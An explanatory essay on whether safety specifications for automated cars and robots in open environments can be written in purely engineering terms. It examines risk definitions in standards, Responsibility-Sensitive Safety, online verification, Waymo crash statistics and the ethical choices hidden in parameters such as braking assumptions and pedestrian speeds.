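# Can safe behaviour in open environments be specified without ethical commitments?

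## What a safety specification is, and what open environments do to it

A safety specification is an explicit statement of how a system must behave to count as safe. Engineers design the system to meet it, then check the finished system against it. Specifications are much harder to write for automated cars and mobile robots, because these machines work among people, in places that nobody can fully describe in advance, and almost everything useful they do there carries some risk. Engineers, lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether a specification for such places can be purely technical or must take a position on ethical questions, such as how much danger one person may impose on another.

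An automated car approaches a row of parked vans on a city street. The vans hide the pavement, and a child could step out between any two of them. The instruction "drive safely" leaves open what the car should do. The Highway Code gives British drivers slightly more guidance. Under *Road users requiring extra care (204 to 225)*, it says they should pass parked vehicles "carefully and slowly", especially ice cream vans, and choose a speed "suitable for the conditions" where children may step into the road. It gives no figure, so human drivers rely on their own sense of what slow means outside a school. The car's planner, the software that chooses its next movements, needs a number or a rule for computing one, and somebody has to choose it. At walking pace, the car could almost always stop in time, but traffic would queue behind it. At the speed limit, it would sometimes hit someone.

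A similar case occurred in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, says an empty Waymo robotaxi was travelling at 17 mph in a 25-mph school zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15-mph zone. A nine-year-old girl got out of a car in a queue near her school and crossed quickly between that car and the large SUV ahead of it. The robotaxi braked but hit her, and she reported minor injuries. The first official notice said she ran from behind a double-parked SUV. As of March 2026, the Board had not determined a probable cause.

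NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, and Waymo judged the collision by different standards. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opened an inquiry into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the hour and the children nearby, and how its makers intended it to behave near schools. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) stresses the braking: the car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, whereas the company's model predicts that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. That comparison appears to start when the child comes into view. The regulator's inquiry also covers the seconds before, when the car was choosing its speed. A car can brake better than any human and still have approached too fast, and being under the posted limit, as this car was, does not show that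 its speed was appropriate.

### Harm, risk and acceptable risk

Most safety engineers take their basic vocabulary from *Safety aspects* (2014), known as Guide 51, which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC wrote for committees that draft safety standards. It defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, and risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. The probability depends on how often people are exposed to the danger, how often the dangerous event occurs, and whether anyone can still avoid or limit the harm. For the parked vans, that means how often the car passes hidden gaps, how often somebody steps out of one, and whether the car or the pedestrian can stop in time.

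The guide does not specify how to combine probability and severity. A common shortcut is to multiply them. If an engineer scores a bruise at 1 and a death at 1,000, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a bruise and a one-in-a-million chance of a death count as equal risks, 0.001 each. Someone who thinks a death is worse than any number of bruises will reject the scores or the multiplication, and measuring the street will not show that they are wrong.

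The same guide defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. ISO/IEC warn that the public tends to misunderstand "safe" as meaning protected from every hazard, and they advise drafters to write "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet". They define tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society", and they list cost effectiveness and fitness for purpose among the factors that help determine it.

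ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for malfunctions in vehicle electronics, defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. FAME's *Unreasonable risk* (2025), an entry in a European glossary of automated mobility, gives two definitions of "unreasonable". The first is statistical, and counts a vehicle's risk as unreasonable if it creates more overall risk to occupants and other road users than a manually driven vehicle in comparable service. The second comes from the ISO standard, where a risk is unreasonable if it is unacceptable in its context "according to valid societal moral concepts". Engineering documents therefore already contain moral language, but this does not prove that engineers must make moral judgements. They might look up society's values as they look up the strength of steel, provided that somebody has published a figure.

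A risk acceptance criterion is a rule that sets which level or pattern of risk is acceptable. For automated cars, the usual criterion is a comparison with human drivers, so the standard depends on which drivers are chosen. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (Nolte, Brettin et al., 2025) found that UN and EU rules use a competently and carefully driven vehicle as the benchmark. It also found that one passage of a German regulation requires no significant danger beyond what is typical of local traffic, while another requires more safety than human drivers achieve. A car that matched the safety record of all local drivers, including drunk and tired ones, would meet the local-traffic criterion but could fail the other two.

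The same review explains why demanding zero risk does not solve the problem. Developers cannot foresee every scenario on a public road, and a car cautious enough to compensate would provide much less of the mobility that people want from it. Yet other passages of the German regulation seem to require the complete absence of danger. Nolte and colleagues argue that these passages, taken literally, would prohibit automated vehicles altogether.

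### From the fenced robot to the city street

Engineers have long dealt with dangerous machines by controlling their surroundings. An industrial robot arm that could kill a person works inside a fence, and a switch on the gate cuts its power when someone enters. The core of its specification is one short rule, that the arm must not move while anyone is inside, and the fence also keeps the list of relevant situations short. ISO/IEC rank such guards just below designs that remove the hazard. They note that employers can often control risk further through training, procedures and protective equipment, which may be lacking in homes and public places.

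Safety engineers call a setting an open environment, or open context, if it is too complex or changes too much for anyone to specify it fully at design time. A street is an example, because it isn't fenced off and its pedestrians aren't trained. In the University of York's *Bounding the open context* (2020), Simon Burton, then head of vehicle systems safety at Bosch, explained that developers have to derive a finite set of safety requirements, each with a clear acceptance criterion, from an environment they can never completely describe. They can test whether a car meets those requirements, but they have no comparable test for whether any requirements are missing.

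Makers can restrict where and when a vehicle operates by defining its operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather and speeds for which they designed the system. A manufacturer may confine its system to stretches of motorway in good weather and rule out overtaking, or confine a driverless taxi to a mapped part of a city. These limits reduce the number of situations the system must handle, but they make the vehicle less useful. Burton points out that they can also create dangers. A car limited to certain lighting conditions has to measure the light continuously, and a narrow domain means more frequent handovers to a human driver, which are risky.

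Even a narrowly defined domain can contain parked vans that hide pedestrians. In *What's Really Different with AI?*, Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) analyse a hypothetical domain of straight inner-city roads with one lane each way, parking lanes, stationary vehicles and pedestrians. The hazard is injury to vulnerable road users, people such as pedestrians and cyclists who have no vehicle body around them. The dangerous behaviour is following the lane at an "inadequate speed", and the safety goal is that the car must prevent collisions with vulnerable road users. They find that the specification omits occluded areas, the places that a parked vehicle hides from the sensors, so it gives the car no basis for slowing down at a gap where it detects nobody. They propose adding these areas to the car's model of the world, requiring the car to respond to hidden road users, and labelling occlusions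 in its training data.

This is real progress and required no moral philosophy, but it still relies on the word "inadequate". A car that had to prevent every collision with a hidden pedestrian could only creep past the vans. The paper also assumes a net risk lower than that of human drivers in comparable conditions, but that risk is a total over many journeys and doesn't set a speed for this street. A manufacturer has to supply the risk figures, which the paper omits on purpose because its example concerns how to connect two kinds of safety analysis.

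### The semantic gap

*Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019), a paper by engineers, a philosopher, a lawyer and a physician, calls this problem the semantic gap, meaning the difference between what people intend a system to do and what its written specification says. Some such gap exists in any complex project, and engineers normally narrow it with reviews and field tests. The paper gives three causes for the gap's growth in autonomous systems.

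One difficulty is that the setting is unpredictable. City traffic mixes participants of many sizes, speeds and abilities, and it shifts over time, partly because people change their behaviour once automated vehicles are around.

Another is the unpredictability of the system itself. A car that has to interpret camera images usually relies on machine learning, and the results can be unstable. In the paper's example, a network gives an 83% probability that part of a video frame shows a pedestrian. In the next frame, which looks the same to a human, it gives 26% for a pedestrian and 67% for a road sign. According to the paper, learning from examples only moves the difficulty from writing down the intended behaviour to showing that the learned behaviour matches it.

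The remaining cause is the transfer of human judgement to the machine. Suppose an obstacle blocks the lane and the only way past crosses a solid line. Many drivers would check the road and cross, although the law forbids it. An automated car that obeys the law may surprise the driver behind and cause a rear-end collision. The old specification didn't say when crossing is acceptable either, but it didn't have to, because the driver decided.

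The same paper gives a similar example from medicine. An experimental advisory system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, uses the electronic patient record to recommend doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs. Some fluid losses are never recorded. The system may therefore suggest more fluid when a doctor at the bedside can tell that the patient already has too much. Its specification covered only the recorded numbers, although the intention was to treat the patient.

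Better maps, sensors and tests reduce uncertainty about streets and software. They help much less with the solid line, because a developer who could forecast traffic perfectly would still have to decide when a small breach of the law is worth a lower chance of a crash. Burton and colleagues expect developers to keep amending specifications after deployment, as they learn how the systems behave in the field and how attitudes to acceptable safety differ between countries. Amendments can also fall short. *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (Chen, 2026) reports on a federal inquiry into whether a 2025 software recall was effective.

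### Ethical commitments, and three questions about them

Before developers can show that a robot or vehicle is safe enough, they have to specify what "sufficiently safe" means for it. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Defining required behaviour* makes this the first stage of the work. It involves four kinds of choice, each of which is an ethical commitment in the sense used here, whether or not anyone states it.

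Someone decides which harms count. Guide 51 defines harm as damage to health, property or the environment. It is less clear whether frightening a pedestrian or making a passenger miss an appointment counts. Nolte and colleagues, in their review of regulation, would extend harm to the violation of anything stakeholders value, including mobility and legality. Someone also decides how much risk people may be exposed to. In the van example, this means deciding how small the chance of hitting a child must be for the car to keep its speed.

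A safety specification also affects who bears the risk. Braking sharply protects the child but may expose the car's occupants to a collision from behind. A fleet could reduce total injuries while shifting some of the remaining ones from passengers to pedestrians, and a criterion based only on the total would miss that shift. The Highway Code addresses this by giving the greatest responsibility for reducing danger to those who can do the greatest harm. Lastly, someone decides what can justify additional risk, such as shorter travel times, steadier traffic or a cheaper sensor.

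This broad definition of "ethical commitment" could seem to settle the argument in advance, because any usable specification will contain something that fits it. An engineer may reply that these are ordinary design parameters and that calling them ethical adds nothing. The dispute is better understood as being about whether technical knowledge alone can justify the choice of parameters, or whether that also requires a reason based on what people owe each other.

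People in this debate often conflate three questions: whether a specification has ethical content, who should supply that content, and whether the machine itself must reason morally. The answers are largely independent. A lorry's speed limiter, for example, is set according to a judgement about lives and delivery times, which a legislature may have made, but the limiter itself does not reason. A specification can therefore have ethical content even if the machine cannot reason morally, and without requiring it to.

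Researchers have proposed designs at several points on this scale. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a process that leaves the moral thinking to people, who formulate social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural rules that software enforces while the system runs. At the far end are machines capable of human-like ethical reasoning, which the philosopher James Moor placed at the top of a four-level scale described in *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026). The same paper notes that anyone who wants to build such a machine on an ethical theory faces uncertainty about which theory to choose.

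There are four competing views on how far a specification for open environments can do without ethical commitments. The engineering view is that technical terms such as distances, speeds and failure rates are enough to specify safety. Opponents of this view think every safety specification involves ethical choices, whether or not its writers notice. Others agree that these choices exist but think legislators and regulators can make them, so that engineers only have to comply. A fourth group would have machines learn safe behaviour from people, in the hope that nobody needs to write the choices down.

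## The view that safety can be specified in engineering terms alone

Many safety engineers would rather set the car's speed past the parked vans with a formula than debate the ethics, and they have good reasons. A formula gives every manufacturer the same answer, and inspectors and courts can check whether a car followed it. Moral philosophers have long argued about risk without producing a figure that a planner could use. On this view, a specification needs measurable distances, speeds, braking rates and failure rates, and ideally a proof that a car which respects them will not cause a crash.

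In the best-known puzzle about automated cars, the car can no longer stop and must hit one person or another. Supporters of this view reply that a car usually gets into that position because it was going too fast or following too closely a few seconds earlier. They argue that a car which always leaves enough room to stop will rarely face that choice, so developers should work on maintaining that room rather than on solving the puzzle.

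### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The best-known attempt to turn this into mathematics is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, wanted an alternative to proving safety by mileage. They put the human rate at one fatal accident per million hours of driving, so at 30 mph a car would need more than 30 million miles to show it was as safe. They assume that society will demand a rate a thousand times lower, which raises the distance to 30 billion miles. Any change to the planning software restarts the count. A record without fatal crashes could also be luck, since a car that causes one per million hours on average has a better than one-in-three chance of completing a million hours without one.

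Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also reject the goal of a car that is never in a crash, and aim for one that never causes a crash. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway cannot prevent the vehicles around it from driving into it, and it could avoid that risk only by staying parked. RSS starts from the duty of care in tort law, the law of civil wrongs, which requires people to take reasonable care when they do things that could harm others. The researchers turn this duty into five rules: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on right of way, be careful where the view is limited, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

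For the rule about hitting someone from behind, RSS computes a minimum gap. It supposes that the car in front suddenly brakes hard. The car behind takes a moment to respond, may still be speeding up during that moment, and then brakes at no less than a guaranteed rate. The gap has to be long enough for both cars to stop without touching:

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)

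Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, and a is its maximum acceleration during that time. After responding, the rear car must brake at a rate of at least b_min, and b_max is the assumed limit on the front car's braking. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers while responding, and the third gives its stopping distance after that. The last term subtracts the distance the front car travels before it stops. If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero.

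Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, about 45 mph, with a response time of 1 second, a = 2, b_min = 4 and b_max = 8 m/s². The rear car covers 21 m while responding, reaches 22 m/s and travels another 60.5 m before stopping. The front car stops in 25 m. The minimum gap is therefore 56.5 m, or nearly three seconds of driving at 20 m/s.

Under RSS, a situation is dangerous when the gap falls below the minimum. After its response time, the rear car must brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car which always does this will never hit the car in front. It starts from a safe position, every dangerous period ends in a safe gap or a standstill, and no collision can happen in between. They extend the argument to sideways movement, junctions and pedestrians, and conclude that no collisions would occur if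 everyone on the road complied. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later used a theorem prover, software that checks each step of a proof, to prove the no-collision result for movement along the lane.

Blame follows from the same definitions. A road user is responsible for a crash if they failed to make the proper response to a dangerous situation. A driver hit from behind at a red light is not responsible, while a driver who cut in too closely is. Some crashes have no clear culprit. For example, if a driver swerves around a stationary vehicle at the last moment, the driver behind may hit that vehicle despite having kept a safe distance from the car that swerved.

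### What justifies the numbers

The algebra is sound, but the result depends heavily on what goes into it. In the example, changing one parameter at a time gives these gaps:

| Parameters | Minimum gap |
|---|---|
| As above (ρ = 1 s, a = 2, b_min = 4, b_max = 8 m/s²) | 56.5 m |
| Front car brakes at 6 m/s² at most | 48.2 m |
| Front car brakes at 10 m/s² at most | 61.5 m |
| Front car could stop instantly | 81.5 m |
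| Rear car guarantees 6 m/s² | 36.3 m |
| Rear car responds in 0.5 s | 40.4 m |

The response time and the rear car's braking are facts about the manufacturer's own product, so engineers can measure them on a test track, with allowances for rain and worn tyres. But the front car belongs to a stranger, and the rear car cannot determine in advance how hard it will brake. Assuming that the front car brakes at 6 m/s² instead of 8 shortens the gap by about 8 m, which lets more cars use the road. If the front car then brakes at 8, a rear car that responds as slowly and brakes as gently as RSS allows will hit it at about 8 m/s, or 18 mph.

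Choosing b_max therefore means accepting some crashes in exchange for better traffic flow. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that an unlimited b_max would make the car treat every vehicle ahead as stationary, which would be unworkable in normal traffic. They want regulators to set reasonable values, and one of their stated aims is a "useful" model that doesn't make cars so defensive that they block the road. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which restates RSS in a logic of obligations and permissions, describes its line between assertive and aggressive driving as social because it depends on what a particular society accepts.

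The choices become harder with pedestrians. For someone standing on a residential road, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume a half-second delay and an acceleration of 2 m/s², and calculate that cars must be able to stay 50 cm away. At the 3.09 m/s² they cite for the sprinter Usain Bolt, the distance would be about a metre. They also decide who has priority. If a pedestrian is waiting at a crossing on a red light, a car with a green light may assume the pedestrian will stay on the pavement, and may drive past at normal speed. If the pedestrian steps out too late for the car to stop, the car is not responsible. Many people would accept that rule for an adult but find it much less convincing for a five-year-old, and measuring how fast five-year-olds run doesn't settle whether the rule is acceptable.

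One of their own examples is a child hidden behind a parked car. Assuming the worst about every hidden space would bring traffic to a halt, so they let the car assume that hidden road users move no faster than a set limit. Suppose the car passes parked vans at 17 mph with a metre to spare. A child who walks out at 1.5 m/s reaches the car's path in two-thirds of a second, during which the car travels about 5 m. A child who runs out at 4 m/s reaches it in a quarter of a second, during which the car travels about 2 m. If the assumed limit is walking pace, the car can go faster, and the running child becomes an "unreasonable situation" for which it did not have to prepare.

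Engineers have tried to standardise these assumptions. The IEEE, a professional engineering association that also writes standards, published IEEE 2846 in 2022 and approved an amendment in 2025. In a presentation shortly before publication, IEEE (2022) defined "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour as technically possible and having "a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". For each of several common situations, the standard lists which aspects of other road users' movement developers must assume to be limited. When a pedestrian crosses the road, for instance, developers must assume limits on the pedestrian's top speed, response time and how quickly the pedestrian changes direction. The presentation gives symbols for the limits but no values.

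The definition replaces a question about reasonableness with one about frequency. This is progress, because how often drivers brake hard can be measured from recordings of traffic. Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) used the standard's method to extract information on road users' behaviour and expressed the resulting assumptions as limits on movement. But recordings give a range of behaviour, and a developer has to pick a point in that range. For example, one driver in a thousand might brake harder than 6 m/s² and one in a hundred thousand harder than 8 m/s². Both rates can be measured, but the definition doesn't determine which driver the car must allow for. That choice depends on how many crashes people will accept in exchange for shorter gaps between vehicles.

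The pedestrian speeds that the working group collected from the literature have a similar spread. They include an average of 1.5 m/s at a crossing without signals, a maximum of 4.6 m/s for jaywalkers in one source and a maximum of 12.4 m/s for running in others. At the time, the group knew of only two such assumptions in regulation. One was a German rule that lets an automated car assume vehicles ahead will brake at no more than 10 m/s², which would make the gap in the example 61.5 m.

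IEEE (2024) followed with a recommended practice for finding values for the limits. IEEE says its methods take account of "different kinds of performance targets of interest". A developer therefore needs a target before deriving a value from the data, and that target is a risk acceptance criterion. In its 2022 presentation, the working group claimed that IEEE 2846 alone provided a framework for acceptable risk. That seems fair if "framework" means a structure that leaves someone else to set the level of risk.

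### Checking every movement as the car drives

RSS uses formulas to compute a minimum distance between each pair of road users, which varies with their speeds. Researchers at the Technical University of Munich developed another method that checks each planned movement against everything that nearby road users might lawfully do. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) calls this method's goal "legal safety", which means that the car never causes an accident, whatever others do within the traffic rules.

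The check has to take place during the journey because nobody could list every traffic situation in advance. A related paper by Pek, Koschi and Althoff, *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, estimates that there are at least 10^82 distinct traffic situations, more than there are atoms in the universe. Their software sits between the planner and the car's controls and repeats the same steps in every planning cycle.

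It begins by computing a reachable set for each nearby road user, meaning every state, such as a position and speed, that this person or vehicle could reach by a given moment. It allows for errors in the sensors. Next it takes the first part of the movement that the planner wants and attaches an emergency ending, such as braking to a stop or swerving onto the hard shoulder. It then computes all the space that the car itself might occupy along this combined path, allowing for imperfect steering. If O_ego(t) is that space at time t, and O_others(t) is the space that other road users might occupy, the test is

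O_ego(t) ∩ O_others(t) = ∅ for every t up to the end of the path.

The two spaces never overlap. If the path passes, the car starts along it while the software looks for the next one. If the software finds no new safe path in time, the car carries out the emergency ending it has already checked.

This strong guarantee holds even if the planner is bad. In tests on recorded city traffic, Pek and colleagues' car executed only safe movements even when its planner did not account for other road users. Developers can therefore use machine learning in the planner without having to prove anything about it. *SanDRA* (2025) applies the same kind of check to driving decisions proposed by a large language model.

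The guarantee depends on assumptions about other people. Pek and colleagues assume that road users stay below a maximum acceleration, don't reverse in their lane, stop accelerating at a set speed and enter only lanes that run in their own direction. When someone violates one of these assumptions, the software drops it for that road user. This helps if the violation comes early enough, but not if a driver swerves across the centre line a car's length away.

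Even the physical limits are open to choice. In their evaluation, Pek and colleagues assume that vehicles accelerate or brake at up to 8 m/s² and pedestrians at up to 0.6 m/s². The RSS example used 2 m/s² for pedestrians. Starting from rest, a pedestrian could cover 1.2 m in two seconds at the lower figure and 4 m at the higher. A car using the higher figure would have to allow for someone standing two metres from its path stepping into it within that time, which a car using the lower figure would rule out.

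Generous assumptions can also slow the automated car down. *Comprehensive Reactive Safety* (2022) describes a fast automated car overtaking a slow one in the next lane. Because the slow car might change lanes, its reachable set covers both lanes, and the automated car has to brake and stay behind it. Pek and colleagues limit the problem by checking only a short stretch of the path, and TUM (2020), the Munich university, reported that the safety software did not impair driving performance in simulations. Gentle emergency braking is more comfortable but takes longer, so the software must predict further ahead and will reject more ordinary movements. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) uses a braking rate of 4 m/s² as a compromise.

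RSS and the early Munich work also both leave out behaviour for which the other road user alone would be to blame, as *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) points out. Their proofs concern crashes that the car causes. They don't establish how many people will get hurt, since a pedestrian who breaks a traffic rule can be hurt as badly as one who doesn't.

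### Fewer crashes than human drivers

A statistical version of the engineering view counts a car as safe enough if it crashes less often, or injures fewer people, per mile than human drivers do, regardless of who is to blame. These rates include crashes from all the causes that the proofs leave out, such as sensor faults, software errors and pedestrians who ignore red lights.

Mobileye's objection to mileage is also somewhat weaker than it was. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Waymo announced 200 million miles without a human driver. That is well above the 30 million that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues thought necessary for a comparison with humans, but less than 1% of the 30 billion needed for their stricter target.

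The latest independent comparison of crash rates comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, used the crash reports that companies must file with the federal government, for 2021 to 2024. The main difficulty was that companies had to report scrapes that ordinary drivers would never report. After removing duplicates and irrelevant cases, the researchers had 736 crashes on public roads with the automation switched on. They read each crash description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 22%.

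Only Waymo discloses its driverless mileage, so the researchers could calculate rates only for Waymo. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. The comparison group, human drivers in the same areas and years, covered about 222 billion miles. Auto Service World, a trade magazine, gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for humans, which makes Waymo's rate 68% lower. For crashes with injuries, the rates were 0.28 and 1.49, a difference of 81%. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often, and other vehicles ran into the back of them 40% less often. Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, but the sample was small.

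These differences are large, and they may understate Waymo's advantage, because about half of all human crashes are never reported to the police. There is less evidence on injuries and deaths. A rate of 0.28 injury crashes per million miles amounts to about 14 crashes over 50 million miles. At the rate that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues used, human drivers would have had one or two fatal crashes over the same distance, so the study cannot show whether Waymo's cars kill fewer people. Its mileage figures also come from Waymo, and its crash descriptions come from the companies.

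*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a single-author preprint, gives a reason for caution about those descriptions. Jang had a language model read the companies' accounts and identify which vehicle struck the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car struck the other vehicle, but the model identified it as the striking vehicle in only 7. Human readers may be harder to mislead, but Teoh and colleagues worked from the same kind of account.

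Jang also found a problem with counting injuries. In about 52% of the driverless crashes, an automated car was empty, so it had no occupants to injure. In one comparison, 28% of driverless crashes caused an injury, against 66% of human crashes. When Jang counted only automated cars with people inside, the driverless figure rose to 44%, so empty cars explained about 42% of the gap. The same effect could account for part of the 81% reduction in injury crashes that IIHS reported. The reduction in injuries is still real, but it comes partly from cars driving empty and doesn't show that they are more careful with pedestrians.

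### Who is harmed, and how

Even a flawless study would not settle whether the right standard is human drivers as a group or the careful and competent driver that some regulations use as a benchmark. Streetsblog SF's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) accepts that "safer than humans" is better than nothing but calls it "an unlivable standard".

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, raise a deeper objection, which has led them to propose new definitions of safety. They argue that a net figure hides who is harmed and how. Suppose that human drivers in a city injure 80 vehicle occupants and 20 pedestrians a year, and that a fleet of automated cars replacing them would injure 30 of each. Total injuries would fall by 40%, so the fleet would pass the test, but pedestrian injuries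 would rise by 50%. Pedestrians would gain little from the cars being safer for occupants, and they would not have been asked whether they accepted the exchange.

So far, Waymo's record does not appear to fit this pattern. Waymo reports that, as of March 2026, its cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than the human benchmark, 85% fewer that injured cyclists and 81% fewer that injured motorcyclists. It puts the pedestrian reduction at 62 crashes, which implies that its cars had about 5 where human drivers would have had 67. This is good evidence that pedestrians as a group are not worse off, at least with this fleet, though the figures are the company's own. It doesn't make the net figure an adequate criterion, because a fleet with the same total but many more injured pedestrians would also have passed.

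The point about how people are harmed is harder to answer with statistics. A human driver who passes a stopped school bus and hits a child cannot defend herself by citing twenty years of careful driving, because a court will ask what she did on that occasion. Koopman and Widen apply the same reasoning to automated cars, so on their view a fleet with an excellent average safety record could still be unsafe if it drives negligently in some recurring situation.

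Engineers can reply that safety is still an engineering problem. If a total obscures the harm to pedestrians, they can set separate limits for pedestrians, cyclists and children. If some behaviour is unacceptable however rarely it does harm, they can prohibit it and test for it. They don't need to choose the limits themselves. From the start, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues asked regulators to set the RSS parameters, and an engineer who receives a value for b_max can build and verify the car without an opinion on what it should be.

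This is a good account of how to divide the work, but it is inconsistent with the claim that engineering terms are enough by themselves. Engineers can express a limit on pedestrian injuries as precisely as a braking distance, but they cannot derive that limit from measurements of cars and roads, so whoever sets it needs a different kind of reason.

Some choices are built into the rules of RSS rather than its adjustable numbers. RSS defines danger by whether a collision could happen, not how bad it would be, so a scraped door and a dead child both count simply as collisions. Its fifth rule requires a car to avoid a crash only if it can do so without causing another. Suppose a child runs into the road and the car can miss her only by swerving into the side of an empty van in the next lane. RSS does not require the swerve, and under RSS the car would be responsible for the damage to the van.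 Most people would probably want the car to hit the van. A regulator who agreed would have to rewrite the rule, because no value of ρ or b_max would make it require the swerve.

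## The view that every safety specification makes ethical choices

Some engineers and philosophers think every safety specification makes ethical choices, even when its writers believe they have relied only on physics. A regulator who rewrote RSS so that the car swerved into the empty van, for example, would be deciding that a child's life matters more than damage to the van. Hardly anyone would object to that decision, but it can't be derived from measurements of cars or roads.

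Goodall (2014), in *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles*, gave an early version of the argument. He pointed out that driving at any reasonable speed involves some risk, even with flawless hardware and perfect sensors, and that accepting this risk and dividing it among people are ethical decisions. For open environments in general, the argument runs as follows:

1. Any useful behaviour in an open environment carries some risk of harm.
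2. Whoever specifies safe behaviour there must therefore settle which harms count, how much risk is acceptable and what may be traded for it.
3. Facts about the machine and its surroundings do not settle these matters.
4. So the specification contains ethical commitments.

"Ethical commitment" has such a broad meaning here that step 4 almost follows from step 2 alone. The real dispute is over step 3.

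### Why some risk remains

The argument assumes that automated cars will sometimes crash, and Goodall doubts that they could avoid every crash even if their equipment never failed. A car with perfect sensors still has to predict what human drivers will do. In his example, a driver approaches a stationary queue at speed and moves into an empty turning lane at the last moment. Until the driver changes lanes, this looks exactly like the start of a rear-end crash. An automated car that took evasive action every time would do it many times a day, which would itself be dangerous. Replacing every human driver would not remove the risk either. By Goodall's figures, about 380,000 crashes in the United States in 2000 involved wildlife, pedestrians or cyclists.

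Stopping can also be dangerous. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) collects incidents involving robotaxis and other automated vehicles. Emergency services in San Francisco reported at least 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work, and the fire department later put the number at 74. Often the car had stopped because it could not handle a situation safely. Nobody showed conclusively that these incidents hurt anyone, but a car that stops to reduce its own risk of a crash endangers people several streets away if it delays a fire engine.

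### Settling a question without stating the answer

A specification can leave out the acceptable level of risk. Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues (2023), in *Risk Management Core*, found that the car-electronics standard ISO 26262 does this. Engineers who follow it classify each dangerous event by how severe the harm could be, how often the vehicle is in the relevant situation, and how well the people involved could control the outcome. The combination determines an integrity level, which determines the precautions they must take. A car built this way still carries some risk, and the people who drew up the classification implicitly accepted it. Step 2 is therefore right that someone must settle how much risk is acceptable, although they need not write down the answer.

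The same is true of which harms count. Under ISO 26262, harm means physical injury to people. A British defence standard that Koopman and Widen cite also counts psychological injury. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, covers injury to animals and damage to property and the environment. Suppose a robotaxi runs over a dog, and seeing it happen traumatises the dog's owner. Under ISO 26262, no harm has occurred. The British definition covers the owner's trauma, and UL 4600 covers the dog. The committees differed, and perhaps disagreed, about what their standards should protect, but none of them made a factual mistake.

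### What the braking distance leaves open

The parked vans are a good test of whether facts can settle the rest. Suppose the car takes half a second to react and then brakes at 8 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road. If someone steps out at a distance d ahead, the car can stop in time provided that

v·t + v²/(2b) ≤ d

where v is its speed, t its reaction time and b its braking rate. Solving for v gives the highest speed from which the car can stop within each distance. The table also shows how long the car takes to drive past 100 m of vans at that speed, and how fast it would hit someone who stepped out only 2 m ahead.

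| Distance the car plans for | Highest speed | Time to drive 100 m | Impact speed if someone steps out 2 m ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 33 km/h (21 mph) | 11 s | 33 km/h |
| 4 m | 18 km/h (11 mph) | 20 s | 18 km/h |
| 2 m | 10.5 km/h (7 mph) | 34 s | No impact |

In the first two rows, the car hits the person at full speed because it covers the 2 m before it starts to brake.

Engineers can improve or correct these figures. If the car takes a full second to react, the highest speed from which it can stop within 10 m falls to 25 km/h. On a wet road that halves the braking rate, it falls to 26 km/h. But the formula only links distances to speeds, and somebody has to decide which distance the car should plan for. People can step out at any distance, including half a metre, so no practical driving speed protects everyone.

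Graubohm, Salem and colleagues (2023) built a more detailed version of this calculation in *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments*. Their model assumes that a person, possibly a child, is about to walk out of every hidden space large enough to hide one. It then computes a speed limit from the car's braking and reaction time, the pedestrian's speed and body width, and the sensors' ability to recognise hidden spaces. Even without worst-case assumptions, the simulated car had to slow down dramatically. The researchers note that prudent human drivers don't usually drive that slowly past parked vehicles.

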